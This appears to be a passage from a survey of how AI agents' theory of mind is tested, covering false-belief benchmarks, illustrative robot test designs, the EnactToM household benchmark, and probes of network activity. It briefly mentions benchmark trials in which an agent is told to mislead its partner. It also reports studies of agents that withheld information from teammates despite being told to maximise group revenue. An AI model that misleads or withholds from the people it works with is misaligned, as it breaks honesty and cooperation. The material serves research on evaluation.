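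The first neural networks the benchmark's creators tested did poorly on most of the tasks, and in 2023 the same group reported that 11-month-old infants had expectations about goals that such networks lacked. But a 2022 model by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, which reasons explicitly about agents' goals and plans, was nearly perfect on most tasks. IRENE, a neural network by Bortoletto and colleagues (2024), set new records on three of the five tasks, improving on earlier results by up to 48.9%. These models were built or trained for the benchmark, so their scores are weak evidence of how the general-purpose models of late 2026 would perform.

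AGENT, by Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, uses 3D animations and compares a model's surprise with human ratings. One of its four scenarios involves hidden state. An agent jumps as it passes behind a screen, which suggests an obstacle is there, and the screen then comes down to reveal either an obstacle or an empty floor. A model with built-in knowledge of physics and planning did better on unfamiliar scenarios than a neural network trained on examples.

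Neither benchmark includes a false-belief test. No agent in the videos is wrong about where anything is, so a model can predict what they will do from the facts alone. A high score shows that a model expects agents to pursue goals sensibly, which is necessary but not sufficient for predicting what a mistaken agent will do.

A tester could add false beliefs with four clips modelled on the study by Onishi and Baillargeon. The ball ends up under the cup at B in all four. In two of the clips the visitor missed the move and thinks it is still at A, and in the other two the visitor saw the move. The visitor then reaches for A or for B. If S(x, y) is the model's surprise when the visitor believes the ball is at x and reaches for y, the effect of belief is:

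[S(A, B) − S(A, A)] + [S(B, A) − S(B, B)]

Each bracket compares a reach that contradicts the visitor's belief with a reach that fits it. If a model predicts that everyone will go to the real ball, its surprise is higher for A than for B by the same amount in both brackets. This difference has opposite signs in the two brackets, so the total is zero. The total is also zero if one of the two reaches is harder for the model to predict regardless of what the visitor saw. A positive total therefore shows that the model's predictions depend on what the visitor saw. A behaviour rule would also give a positive total, so the test does not exclude one.

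### A goggles test for the robot

The following design is an illustration and not a published experiment. It combines the barriers of Kano and colleagues with the robot's three cups.

The tester makes two black barriers that look identical from more than a metre away. One is a solid board, and the other is a fine mesh that a camera can see through when held right up to it. The robot has never dealt with people behind barriers like these and, as far as the tester can establish, neither has anybody in its training data.

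Each trial begins with the robot alone. It moves its camera up to one of the barriers while a toy stands on the far side, and either sees the toy or doesn't. The tester then takes the barrier to the other end of the room. The visitor comes in and watches someone put a ball under one of the cups. The visitor then faces the table from either behind or in front of the barrier while the same person openly moves the ball to a second cup. The third cup stays empty. The robot sees all of this. The visitor then walks to the table, and the robot slides a plate to the cup it expects the visitor to choose.

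Once the visitor arrives, the robot's camera records the same kind of scene whether the barrier is the mesh or the board. In a simulator, the tester can make the frames identical. In the table, "old" means the cup where the ball started, "new" means the cup where it is now, and "third" means the cup that never held it.

| What the robot does | Mesh, visitor behind it | Board, visitor behind it | Mesh, visitor in front | Board, visitor in front |
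|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts from where the ball really is | New | New | New | New |
| Follows a rule that people behind any barrier miss what happens | Old | Old | New | New |
| Goes back to the old cup whenever it has just failed to see through something | New | Old | New | Old |
| Works out that the visitor missed the move, and expects a mistake | New | Old or third | New | New |
| Works out what the visitor saw, and predicts from the resulting belief | New | Old | New | New |

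Only the last row has the old cup in the second column and the new cup in every other column. The trials with the visitor in front of the barrier are a control, because experience with the board might change the robot's behaviour in a way unrelated to the visitor. The test includes a third cup because of the children who expected Maxi to go to either of the wrong boxes. A robot that guesses between the old cup and the third would rarely reach a pass mark of 30 out of 40 trials in each condition, as used in the cups specification.

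If the robot gives the same answer with both barriers, the tester needs to know whether it remembered which one it had looked through. Many robot control models keep only a few seconds of video and would have lost this information long before the visitor moved. The tester should therefore add trials without a visitor, in which the robot chooses between watching the cups from behind the barrier and from a worse position that is certain to have a view. A robot that remembers which barrier it looked through should go behind the mesh but not the board. If it chooses correctly in these trials but still treats the visitor the same way with both barriers, it knows what the barrier does but isn't applying that knowledge to the visitor.

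A robot that matches the last row could still be using the critic's abstract rule about clear lines of sight. One way to test this is to have somebody behind the solid board tell the visitor aloud that the ball is now under the new cup. The visitor then has a true belief about the ball without a clear line of sight to it. A robot that relies on lines of sight will still slide the plate to the old cup.

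## Tests that need the agent to act on another's belief

In the goggles test, the robot slides a plate to the cup it expects the visitor to choose. This action only reports the robot's prediction, as a spoken answer would. A robot that works with people has to use its predictions to choose other actions, and it may predict well but still choose badly.

Suppose Nora leaves her keys in a hall drawer and goes upstairs. Her household robot then sees one person move the keys to the kitchen table and another take out the bins. Nora comes down in a hurry, and the robot has time for one short sentence. If she watched from the stairs as the keys were moved, the news about the bins is more useful. If she missed the move, the robot should tell her where the keys are. In that case, a robot could correctly answer "in the drawer" when asked where Nora thinks her keys are, and still tell her about the bins.

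Literal theory of mind is the ability to report another's belief when asked. Functional theory of mind is the ability to choose the right action because of that belief. The distinction comes from *Position*, which measures the functional kind by regret, the reward an agent misses by not responding to its partner in the best possible way:

regret = Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the agent's reward in round t, and r*ₜ is the reward the best response would have earned. In one experiment, language models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so random play has a regret of about 1 per round. LLaMA-2 70B, an open model from 2023 that is now long out of date, predicted 96.8% of the opponent's moves. Its regret was 0.971 per round, but would have been 0.048 if it had played the winning reply to its own predictions.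 The experiment shows that a tester can't infer the functional score from the literal one, although the opponent had no false belief for the model to track.

### How EnactToM builds a task

EnactToM, the household benchmark from the first section, dates from May 2026 and scores both abilities on the same tasks. A team usually has two or three language-model agents. Each agent cannot enter some rooms and can send only a few messages. In 172 of the 300 tasks, it can message only certain partners.

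Juneja and colleagues write the goals with an operator, K, that stands for "knows that":

- K(B, bowl on table) means that agent B knows the bowl is on the table. It becomes true when B sees the bowl there or receives a message about it.
- K(A, K(B, bowl on table)) means that agent A knows that B knows.

An AI coding agent writes each task, and the procedure has five steps:

1. The coding agent receives a house and writes the goal, nesting the K operators one, two or three deep.
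2. It divides the facts that the team needs into private secrets. A secret can name a target or a forbidden room, but it can't tell an agent whom to inform.
3. A program checks the nesting, and two language models grade the task for faults, such as an agent with nothing useful to do.
4. Agents attempt the task with all secrets revealed to everyone. If they fail, the problem lies in finding or handling objects, and the coding agent has to revise the task.
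5. A target model attempts the task with the secrets kept private. The task enters the benchmark only if the model fails.

Without the fourth step, 51% of the generated tasks were impossible for the agents even with full information. Agents with full information don't need to send messages, so this check doesn't show that they can manage a conversation while they work. It also doesn't show that every model tested later could handle the physical part of the tasks.

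Another comparison is better evidence that the difficulty is in deciding what to share. When Juneja and colleagues included instructions in the secrets, such as whom to ask and whom to tell, average success rose from 26.7% to 43.5%.

In one failed run, a picture frame had to go on kitchen cabinet 43. Agent 0 knew this but could not enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knew the frame was in a closet but could not enter that closet. Agent 2 could fetch the frame but knew neither where it was nor where it had to go. Agent 0 should have passed on the cabinet number at once, but it spent 15 turns on other chores. Meanwhile, agent 1 guessed cabinet 40 and sent agent 2 there with the frame. Agent 0 named the right cabinet only when the episode was almost over.

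A team succeeds if every object ends up in the right place and state. The K operators supply the belief questions that each agent answers after the episode, and don't affect whether the team succeeds. For example, an agent might be asked to predict what agent 2 would report about whether a cabinet is open. Each model attempts each task three times, and the strictest measure counts only tasks completed in all three runs, because a single success may be luck.

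### What the zero on the hard split means

EnactToM has a standard split and a hard split, each with 150 tasks. On the hard split, none of the seven models completed any task in all three runs, yet they averaged 45.0% on the belief questions. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often state what their partners know but can't reliably use it.

The headline figures of 45.0% for answers and 0.0% for action are calculated differently. The 45.0% is an average over single runs, and the matching average for action is 5.2%. The 0.0% counts only tasks where the model succeeded in all three runs, and the matching figure for answers is 16.4%. The 0.0% adds little information to the 5.2%, because if every task were equally hard, a model that succeeded in 5.2% of runs would succeed three times in a row on only about one task in 7,000. Gemini-Pro's eight successes on the hard split came on eight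 different tasks.

The table gives the percentage of single runs in which each model acted or answered correctly.

| Model | Standard: acts | Standard: answers | Hard: acts | Hard: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
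| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |
| Average | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

On the standard split, the average gap between answering and acting disappears. Gemini-Pro acted correctly in 39.2% of runs and answered correctly in 27.5%, and three other models also did better at acting. On the hard split, all seven models answered more accurately than on the standard split, so the gap there comes partly from higher literal scores. If the hard tasks differed only in requiring harder reasoning about partners, the answers should have become worse too.

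Part of the gap comes from how the coding agent produced the hard tasks. It worked from example tasks, and the target models had failed 90% of the examples for the hard split and 80% of those for the standard split. Models failed a task if they did not act correctly, so this selection lowers the scores for action but not the scores for answers. The hard split is useful for finding weaknesses, but its scores don't measure how often models would fail at ordinary household coordination.

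The scores are also less precise than they look. The percentages and error bars are consistent with a sample of about 40 tasks from each split. Juneja and colleagues counted missing runs of Kimi-K2.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2 as failures, which may help explain why DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 0% on the standard split but 36.7% on the hard one. Agents can also earn points by guessing, because each question has only three possible answers (true, false or don't know). On a task with one question, a random choice would be right a third of the time.

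Asking the questions at the end of an episode causes another problem, because by then the agent may have learned from later messages that its partner was missing a fact. A correct answer then doesn't show that the agent knew this when it should have sent the fact. A tester could copy the episode just before the decision, ask the question in the copy and let the original continue. The agent would answer from what it knew at the time, and the question could not prompt it to act in the original.

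### Why an informed agent may stay silent

Juneja and colleagues read 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In seven, an agent withheld a crucial fact until a partner had acted on a wrong guess. In four, agents sent scarce messages to the wrong recipient or about something unimportant. In another eight, an agent did its physical job but did not make sure a teammate knew. Since success depends only on the physical result, this last omission can explain a failure only if the teammate needed the information to act.

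An agent may withhold a fact even when it knows that its partner lacks it, so withholding doesn't prove that the agent misjudged its partner's knowledge. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes agents that failed to send information even though sending it carried no penalty, their partners could ask for it, and the agents had been told to maximise the group's revenue. Testers can check for this kind of failure by adding trials in which the partner asks for the missing fact. An agent that ignores the request has some problem other than misjudging what its partner knows.

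*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible reasons for a gap between literal and functional scores. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it unprompted, or it may represent the belief without connecting it to its choice of action. Prompting a model to think about its partner before acting has improved results in some games, which supports the second explanation. A tester could check this explanation in EnactToM by adding a general instruction to consider what each partner has seen, without naming the fact to send. The section "Reading beliefs from inside the network" discusses the third explanation.

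Nobody appears to have published EnactToM results for models newer than these seven. *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot benchmark from September, still cites the 0% score on the hard split. The scores cover only models from the first half of 2026 and earlier, and the strongest models available in December may do much better.

### Watching, answering and acting

Many tests that use video and simulated bodies never let the model act. MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM show the model videos of people in a simulated home and ask multiple-choice questions about their beliefs and goals. SoMi-ToM does much the same with scenes from Minecraft. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing benchmarks for this lack of live interaction.

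*MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) requires a model to plan actions as well as infer beliefs. In one of its 590 scenarios, Alice puts an apple on the kitchen table and leaves. David moves it to the refrigerator, and Alice comes back and walks around. After watching the whole video, the model writes down what it thinks Alice believes, what it has decided to do, and a list of actions, such as opening the refrigerator and taking her the apple. Nobody carries out the actions, and the score depends on how well the list matches a reference list.

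GPT-4o produced 2.9% of the reference actions, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 2.5%, and people produced only 26.3%. People surely know how to fetch an apple, so the measure probably gives low scores to sensible plans that differ from the reference. The models' scores are therefore poor evidence of whether their plans would have helped Alice.

A successor, *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, June 2026), does carry out the actions. It connects the model to a running simulation, where the model must decide when to help as well as how. The model should not step in just because someone has a false belief. If David wrongly thinks the apple is on the table but is busy with something else, the robot should wait until he looks for it.

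GPT-5.4 intervened in time in 10.6% of the episodes that required help and stayed silent in 99.5% of those that didn't. The average of the two is 55%, but a robot that never does anything would average 50%. GPT-5.4 completed only 3.8% of tasks. MindClaw, a system designed for the benchmark, intervened in time in about 36% of the episodes that required help and completed 14.4% of tasks. It keeps one record of where things are and another of where each person thinks they are, much like the two estimates the robot needs for the ball and the visitor. Without either record, it completed no tasks. But this doesn't show how much the record of beliefs contributed, because both records were removed together. A better comparison would remove only the record of beliefs.

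*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) presents MOSAIC, a benchmark in which two agents both act. One knows which of two boxes contains money. The other has ten rounds to find out by watching the informed agent's movements, gaze and facial expressions, and it can ask a question in three of those rounds. The informed agent should help in some trials and mislead in others. The section "What the results mean for deception and oversight" covers the trials in which it should mislead.

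Yan and colleagues score the informed agent and the searching agent separately, which shows where the helping fails. When InternVL 14B was the informed agent, it usually moved and looked towards the right box, but the searching agent's choice was almost unrelated to these signals. Several other models tended to choose the same box whatever happened. A system with a hand-built component for reasoning about beliefs succeeded, so success is possible. However, the models had at most 15 billion parameters, and no people took the test for comparison.

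| Benchmark | What the agent watches | What it answers | Does it act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA, MuMA-ToM, SoMi-ToM | Recorded scenes | Multiple-choice questions | No |
| MindPower | A finished video | Writes out beliefs and a plan | No |
| MindHelper | A live scene | Nothing | Yes, or it stays silent |
| MOSAIC | A live scene | Its partner's questions | Yes |
| EnactToM | A live scene | Belief questions at the end | Yes |

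A team can also fail because of poor communication. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates three possible causes: the message format can't carry the necessary information, the sender picks the wrong information, or the recipient doesn't use it. A sender's model of its partner matters mainly for picking the information. To test only that choice, a tester can replace the partner with a simple program that always acts correctly on what it has seen and received.

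### Telling everyone everything

In MOSAIC's helping trials, the searching agent never knows at the start where the money is. The informed agent can therefore help by going to the right box every time, without considering what its partner knows. Most cooperative tasks have a similar weakness. If sending messages carries no penalty, an agent can give its partners whatever they need by broadcasting everything it knows. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) warns that better coordination is not in itself evidence that agents attribute mental states to each other.

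EnactToM limits the number of messages in every task to make broadcasting harder. But as Juneja and colleagues describe it, the limit doesn't cover the length of a message. In the 128 tasks that don't restrict who can message whom, an agent might be able to send everybody all its secrets in one message on the first turn. If every agent did this, the team would be in nearly the same position as in the check that agents must pass before a task is accepted, where all secrets are revealed.

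A tester should therefore run a hand-coded broadcaster, for the same reason that the object-permanence tests need a memoryless agent. The broadcaster would send all its secrets at the start, then leave the physical work to an ordinary model. If this team does well, success on those tasks doesn't require modeling the partner. Limiting the length of each message would prevent this strategy, since the sender would have to choose what to include.

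Tests can also score how much agents communicate. In *ToM2C* (2021), agents that inferred their partners' goals needed to send much less than agents that broadcast their observations. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) counts it as an error when an agent repeats something it or its partner has already shared.

In a text game from *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026), the player reads about people who enter and leave a room while others move objects between containers. A teammate will then have to name what is in one container, and a correct answer earns a point. The player can tell the teammate the answer, which loses half a point, or pass and lose nothing. Telling is worthwhile only if the teammate would otherwise get it wrong, so the penalty exposes broadcasting, where a player shares the answer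 regardless of what the teammate believes.

In some scenarios the teammate saw the last change and knows the answer. In others the teammate missed it and has a false belief. In a third type the teammate left the room but still has a true belief, because nothing changed or because somebody put the object back. Ackerman balanced the scenarios so that a player who always tells, or always passes, is right half the time.

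Models that had to choose without first reasoning in writing often told the teammate something the teammate already believed. Without that reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, but the most recent ones did as well as the ten people tested. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect, and the largest improvement was in not sending unnecessary messages.

Ackerman also tested harder versions of the stories. When models answered without written reasoning, extra events that changed nobody's knowledge had little consistent effect on accuracy, but extra changes in what someone knew or believed lowered it. This suggests that the successful models were following these changes and not just reacting to the length of the story. But the game describes every event in words, so it doesn't test whether a robot would notice who was watching.

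Nora's keys can provide an embodied version. The design below is an illustration, not a published experiment. The robot can say where the keys are, which loses it points, silently put them back in the drawer without losing points, or do nothing. It has practised the first two actions. Putting the keys back lets the robot help without talking, much as agents in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) influence what others believe by sending them to rooms where they will see particular things. The last two columns show whether two simple rules lead to the best action.

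| What Nora saw | Where she will look | Best action | Always tell her | Tell her if she was away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys moving from the drawer to the table | Table | Do nothing | Wrong | Right |
| The keys in the drawer, but not their move to the table and back | Drawer | Do nothing | Wrong | Wrong |
| The keys in the drawer, but not their move to the table | Drawer | Put the keys back | Wrong | Wrong |
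| Nothing, because she has only just arrived | Anywhere | Tell her | Right | Right |

The third and fourth rows distinguish a false belief from ignorance. Putting the keys back in the drawer helps only if Nora expects to find them there, so a robot that registers only that she doesn't know where they are has no reason to prefer putting them back. EnactToM's K operator can't represent this distinction because it records only whether an agent knows a fact.

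The tester should report the four conditions separately, since a robot that never does anything would get half of them right. Even a robot that chooses correctly in all four may be following a behaviour rule, so the tester would still need something like the goggles test.

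## Reading beliefs from inside the network

If a household robot lets Nora go to the empty drawer, it may have no estimate of where she thinks her keys are, or it may have one that doesn't affect what it does. Its behaviour is the same either way, but it needs a better memory or more information in the first case, and training in how to act on its estimate in the second. A tester can look for the estimate in the network's internal activity, then change that activity and see whether the robot acts differently.

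### Building a probe

The usual tool is a probe, the small model described in the first section. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) sets out the procedure for π0.5. The researchers feed recorded robot runs into the model, whose weights stay fixed, and save the activity at each layer as a list of numbers. They label each list with the fact of interest and fit a linear function from the numbers to the labels. For the three cups, such a probe could take this form:

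p(k) = exp(wₖ · z + cₖ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · z + cⱼ)

- z is the list of numbers from one layer at one moment.
- wₖ and cₖ are the weights and the constant that the probe learns for cup k.
- p(k) is the probability the probe gives to cup k. Dividing by the sum over all the cups makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The tester can train this probe on the ball's true location, with a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct cup. The average penalty is lowest when the probe's probabilities for activity z match how often the ball is under each cup when that activity occurs. If the robot's activity reflects both the possible swap and the empty peek, the probe should settle near 0.19 for A and 0.81 for B. The tester can compare these probabilities with the correct belief state at every moment, not just when the robot reaches.

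Testers usually keep probes simple, because a powerful probe might infer a belief that the robot itself hasn't inferred. For example, the network's activity might separately encode that the cups may have moved and that the peek was empty. A large enough probe could combine these facts by Bayes' rule even if the robot never does.

Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, pass activity from one copy of a language model to a second full copy, which then answers questions about what two negotiators believe and want. The answers were usually most accurate with activity from the first few layers. For one negotiator's beliefs, accuracy with Llama-3-8B was 24% at the lowest layer and 9% at layer 24. They conclude that early layers encode mental states. But activity in early layers is closest to the words of the conversation, so the second copy may have inferred the answers from those words.

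### Is the information there?

A high score on the recordings used to train a probe means little, so the probe should be tested on new recordings that show new situations. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, probed a language model that moves through a small grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. They kept every occurrence of a fifth of the task's 142 possible states out of the training data. In these unfamiliar states, a probe correctly identified the model's exact square 34.8% of the time, compared with 2.6% for guessing. If they had split the recordings at random, the same state would have appeared in both the training and test data, and the probe could have succeeded by recognising it.

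Another control is to retrain the probe on scrambled labels. These labels have no real relationship to the recordings, so a score above chance on the test recordings suggests a leak, such as near-identical frames from one run appearing in both the training and test sets.

As in the surprise tests, the tester needs an untrained copy of the network as a baseline. Random weights still pass on a jumbled version of the input, in which a probe may be able to find a visible ball.

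A robot study shows why this comparison matters. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept a scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object in plain view. In simulation, four robot models still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. Yet in the two models tested, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a linear probe identified the newly requested object almost perfectly. The probe used activity at the positions of the instruction's words, one of which names the object, and it did just as well before the models' final training on these tasks. It might also have succeeded on a network with random weights. The result shows that the network still contained information about the instruction, but not that the models had determined which object to pick up.

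### Is it more than the current view gives?

A probe for hidden state also has to find something that the agent can't currently see. In *Present but Not Remembered*, Liao and Cao (2026) separated such information from what the current frame shows. They tested Octo-Small, a robot model that receives the current and previous frames, and scored probes by R², the share of the variation in the target that the probe predicts. A probe for the previous frame's contents reached 0.389. They then predicted the previous frame from the current one, subtracted that prediction and probed for the remainder. The best of 81 versions reached only 0.019, and with scrambled labels the score was about zero. A larger Octo model and a model of another design, CronusVLA, gave similar results.

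So nearly everything the probe could recover about the previous frame was also available in the current one. But the frames came from ordinary demonstrations, and something had gone out of view between frames in at most 3 of the 250 pairs. With hardly any hidden state to remember, the result doesn't show that these models would lose track of a hidden ball. Liao and Cao also looked only for linear traces of the previous frame, and they acknowledge that a model could store something more abstract, such as its progress through a task.

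The cups allow a stricter test because, with the controls described earlier, the final view contains no information about where the ball is. If a probe of the network's activity can still locate the ball better than chance, that information must come from memory.

### Recurrent agents and the true belief state

The idea that an agent's memory might act as a belief state predates these robot models. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, tested it without a probe. Their agent played ten rounds with two levers, one of which always gave a reward, and carried its memory from round to round. A second agent lost its memory after each round but was told, from the second round on, which lever gave the reward. Both averaged 9.5 wins out of 10. Alver and Precup concluded that the first agent's memory served as a belief about which lever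 was rewarded. However, an agent whose memory held only the rule "repeat the last winning move" would have scored the same.

Lambrechts and colleagues directly compared the network's memory with the correct belief. In one of their tasks, an agent learns at the start of a corridor whether to turn up or down at the far end, 50 squares away. They measured mutual information, the number of bits of information the network's activity contains about that belief. The maximum possible was 6.67 bits, and the best networks reached about 6.5. No network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. Information and reward also rose together when 30% of moves went in a random direction, which made the correct belief uncertain.

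They then added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. During training, the network's activity came to share more information with the belief about the useful variables and less with the belief about the useless ones. But the useless information did not disappear, and with four such variables, the network still held more bits about them than about the corridor, because there was more to know about them. A tester who finds a fact inside a network therefore can't assume that it matters to the agent. And a robot whose training never rewarded it for finding hidden things may not have learned to keep track of them.

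Lambrechts and colleagues measured the networks throughout training, which partly provides the comparison with an untrained network. They showed that information and reward rise together, but they did not alter the networks' activity, so they did not show that the agents used the information. They measured the information with another neural network, which may have extracted more than the agents could.

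*Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a very simple memory can hold an exact belief if each state leads to only one next state. The memory stores logarithms of the probabilities, up to a constant. In the cups example, the log odds of B over A are −0.85 before the peek. An empty peek is ten times as likely with the ball at B as at A, so the memory only has to add 2.30. The total is 1.45, which gives probabilities of 0.81 for B and 0.19 for A. A possible swap is harder because it mixes the two probabilities, and adding a fixed number to their logarithms can't do that. The proof doesn't show that a trained robot's memory works this way.

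### Does the agent use it?

A probe can find information that the agent doesn't use. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), probes on vision-language models identified the items in a correct solution more accurately than they predicted whether the model would answer correctly. V-JEPA 2's encoder represented a ball in a closed box, but its predictor didn't retain that information.

To test whether the agent uses what its network encodes, the tester replaces part of the network's activity with activity from another run and watches what the agent does. If the ball was under B in that run, the robot should now reach for B. The tester should try several layers, since *From Perception to Integration* (2026) found that such edits changed vision-language models' answers only at some layers. A random change of the same size serves as a control, because almost any large disturbance can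 change an action.

Liao and Cao replaced Octo-Small's activity for the previous frame with activity from another recording. Because the model's actions vary at random, they subtracted the change measured when the activity was replaced with itself. At the lowest layer, the remaining change in the action was 0.356 when the current frame was clear and 0.481 when it was black. By layer 6, it was below 0.05 in both cases, although a probe could still read the previous frame there. They infer that the model relies more on past frames when it can't see the current one, and that it stops using past frames by the middle of the network.

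One likely reason for the mismatch at layer 6 is that the part of the network that computes the action had already copied the relevant information. The original would still be readable but would no longer affect the action. An edit at a single late layer could therefore miss information that the agent had used earlier.

A changed action doesn't prove sensible use either. When Liao and Cao blacked out the current frame and inserted activity from the model's own clear previous frame, the action came no closer to the normal one. With CronusVLA, however, donor activity did move the action towards the donor's. These tests only compared predicted actions, and no robot moved.

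A tester who can't inspect the network's internals can use the cruder method of adding the relevant fact to the agent's input. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) took cases where embodied agents had neglected an observation and added a correct description of the world to their history, which markedly raised their success rate. The agents could evidently act on the right information when it was stated explicitly, but the result doesn't show whether they had originally failed to update their estimate of the world or had updated it and then ignored it.

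### Where another's belief and the facts must differ

A probe can seem to read another agent's belief when it only reads the ball's place. If the visitor watches every swap, its belief always matches the ball's place, so such a probe will look perfect. If the visitor's beliefs are all false and there are two hiding places, a probe can read the ball's place and reverse it. The tester needs equal numbers of true and false beliefs, with the ball equally often in each place for both kinds, so that the ball's place carries no information about the belief.

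The same problem affects models' answers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) made 1,296 short videos for *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, showing two agents in a three-room grid, with matching true-belief and false-belief versions. A closed door stops an agent from seeing what happens beyond it. Given frames and a text description, GPT-4o was right about every false belief but only 6.2% of true ones. It apparently treated the agent as mistaken whether or not the door was open.

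Li and colleagues then probed the attention heads of two open models, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in the input. In the false-belief stories, the labels for what the agent believed differed from those for what an all-seeing observer would believe. From the middle layers onwards, the activity of many heads distinguished correct from incorrect statements of the agent's belief. To alter the models' behaviour, the researchers chose the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their activity in the direction that the probes associated with a correct statement.

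| Percent correct | True belief | False belief | Both in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 100.0 | 6.2 |
| LLaVA-Next-Video | 53.2 | 42.8 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-Next-Video, altered | 63.8 | 51.6 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 26.6 | 97.0 | 23.6 |
| Qwen2-VL, altered | 60.4 | 97.4 | 31.2 |

LLaVA's score rose from 0.8% to 22.0%, but making its answers less consistent would also have raised it, because random answers to two-way questions get both questions in a pair right 25% of the time. Its average over the two kinds of story, which rose from 48% to 58%, is better evidence of improvement.

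Qwen2-VL's average rose from 62% to 79%, but its scores after the edit are inconsistent. If it got 60.4% of true beliefs and 97.4% of false ones right in the same pairs, it must have got both right in at least 57.8% of pairs, but the reported figure is 31.2%. Pushing the activity towards the agent's viewpoint helped more than pushing it towards the all-seeing one, which suggests that the direction mattered. The models only watched and answered, so the study doesn't show whether the same edit would change how a robot treats a person.

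### Following a belief through a language model

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, explain in more detail how a model arrives at such an answer. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob uses beer, and then Carla uses coffee. The researchers ask the model what one character believes a container holds. They mainly studied Llama-3-70B, using 80 stories whose questions it had answered correctly.

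In their account, the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. To answer the question, it uses the markers for the character and the container to find the marker for the drink, then follows that marker back to the word for the drink. They call each of these retrievals a lookback.

The researchers' best evidence comes from copying the model's activity at the final position from a donor story into the original story. The original story's answer is coffee, the second drink mentioned. The donor story has different drinks, and its answer is tea, the first one mentioned. When the researchers copied the activity after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but the answer to neither story. This makes sense if the copied activity represented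 "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.

They also changed who could see whom. In one story, Bob can't observe Carla, so the right answer about Bob's belief is "unknown". When they copied in activity from a version where Bob can see her, the model named the drink instead. Copying only at the sentence about visibility worked up to layer 23, and copying only at the question worked from layer 31. Between those layers, they had to change both places together, as expected if the model was matching a marker at the question to one in the sentence.

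This is much stronger evidence of use than a probe alone, because the edits produced specific answers that the account had predicted. But in the main stories, characters either know something or don't. Nobody secretly replaces Bob's beer, so no character holds a false belief. The text also states who can see whom, which a robot would have to work out from faces, walls and doors.

### The belief-action gap

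Once a tester has an estimate of what an agent believes, the next step is to check whether its action fits that belief. Okcu and colleagues define the belief-action gap as the expected value an agent loses by not taking the best single action under its own decoded belief:

R = maxₐ′ Σₛ b(s) g(s, a′) − Σₛ b(s) g(s, a)

- b(s) is the probability that the decoded belief gives to state s.
- g(s, a) is the value to the agent of where action a leads from state s.
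- a is the action it took, and a′ stands for each action it could have taken.

They report this together with the value of perfect information, which is how much the agent could gain on average by learning the true state before it acts. The sum of the two is the agent's expected loss compared with choosing the best action in every state.

Suppose lifting the right cup has a value of 1 for the robot and lifting any other has a value of 0. If the robot's belief is 0.19 for A and 0.81 for B, reaching for A has an expected value of 0.19 and reaching for B has an expected value of 0.81. If it reaches for A, its choice is 0.62 below the better option.

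| Decoded belief (A, B) | Robot reaches for | Belief-action gap | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19, 0.81 | B | 0 | 0.19 |
| 0.19, 0.81 | A | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| 1, 0 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | A | 0 | 0.5 |

In the third row, the robot never allowed for the swap. Its belief is poor, but its action fits that belief, so the gap is zero. A small gap therefore doesn't mean the agent is right.

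Okcu and colleagues measured the gap in 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b, an open language model. At every step, the model received the whole grid and was told whether it had the key, but saw nothing from earlier steps. Because nothing relevant was hidden, the study tests how the model uses information about the state, not whether it remembers earlier observations. The researchers obtained the beliefs from probes and inferred the values from the model's choices.

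When Okcu and colleagues made the model act at once, the average gap was 0.467. When it reasoned in writing first, the gap was 0.268. In states the probes had not trained on, the gap fell from 0.316 to 0.199. The decoded beliefs did not become more precise, and the probe's accuracy for the exact square in these states fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. The researchers conclude that reasoning made the model's actions fit its beliefs better without giving it a more precise estimate of the state.

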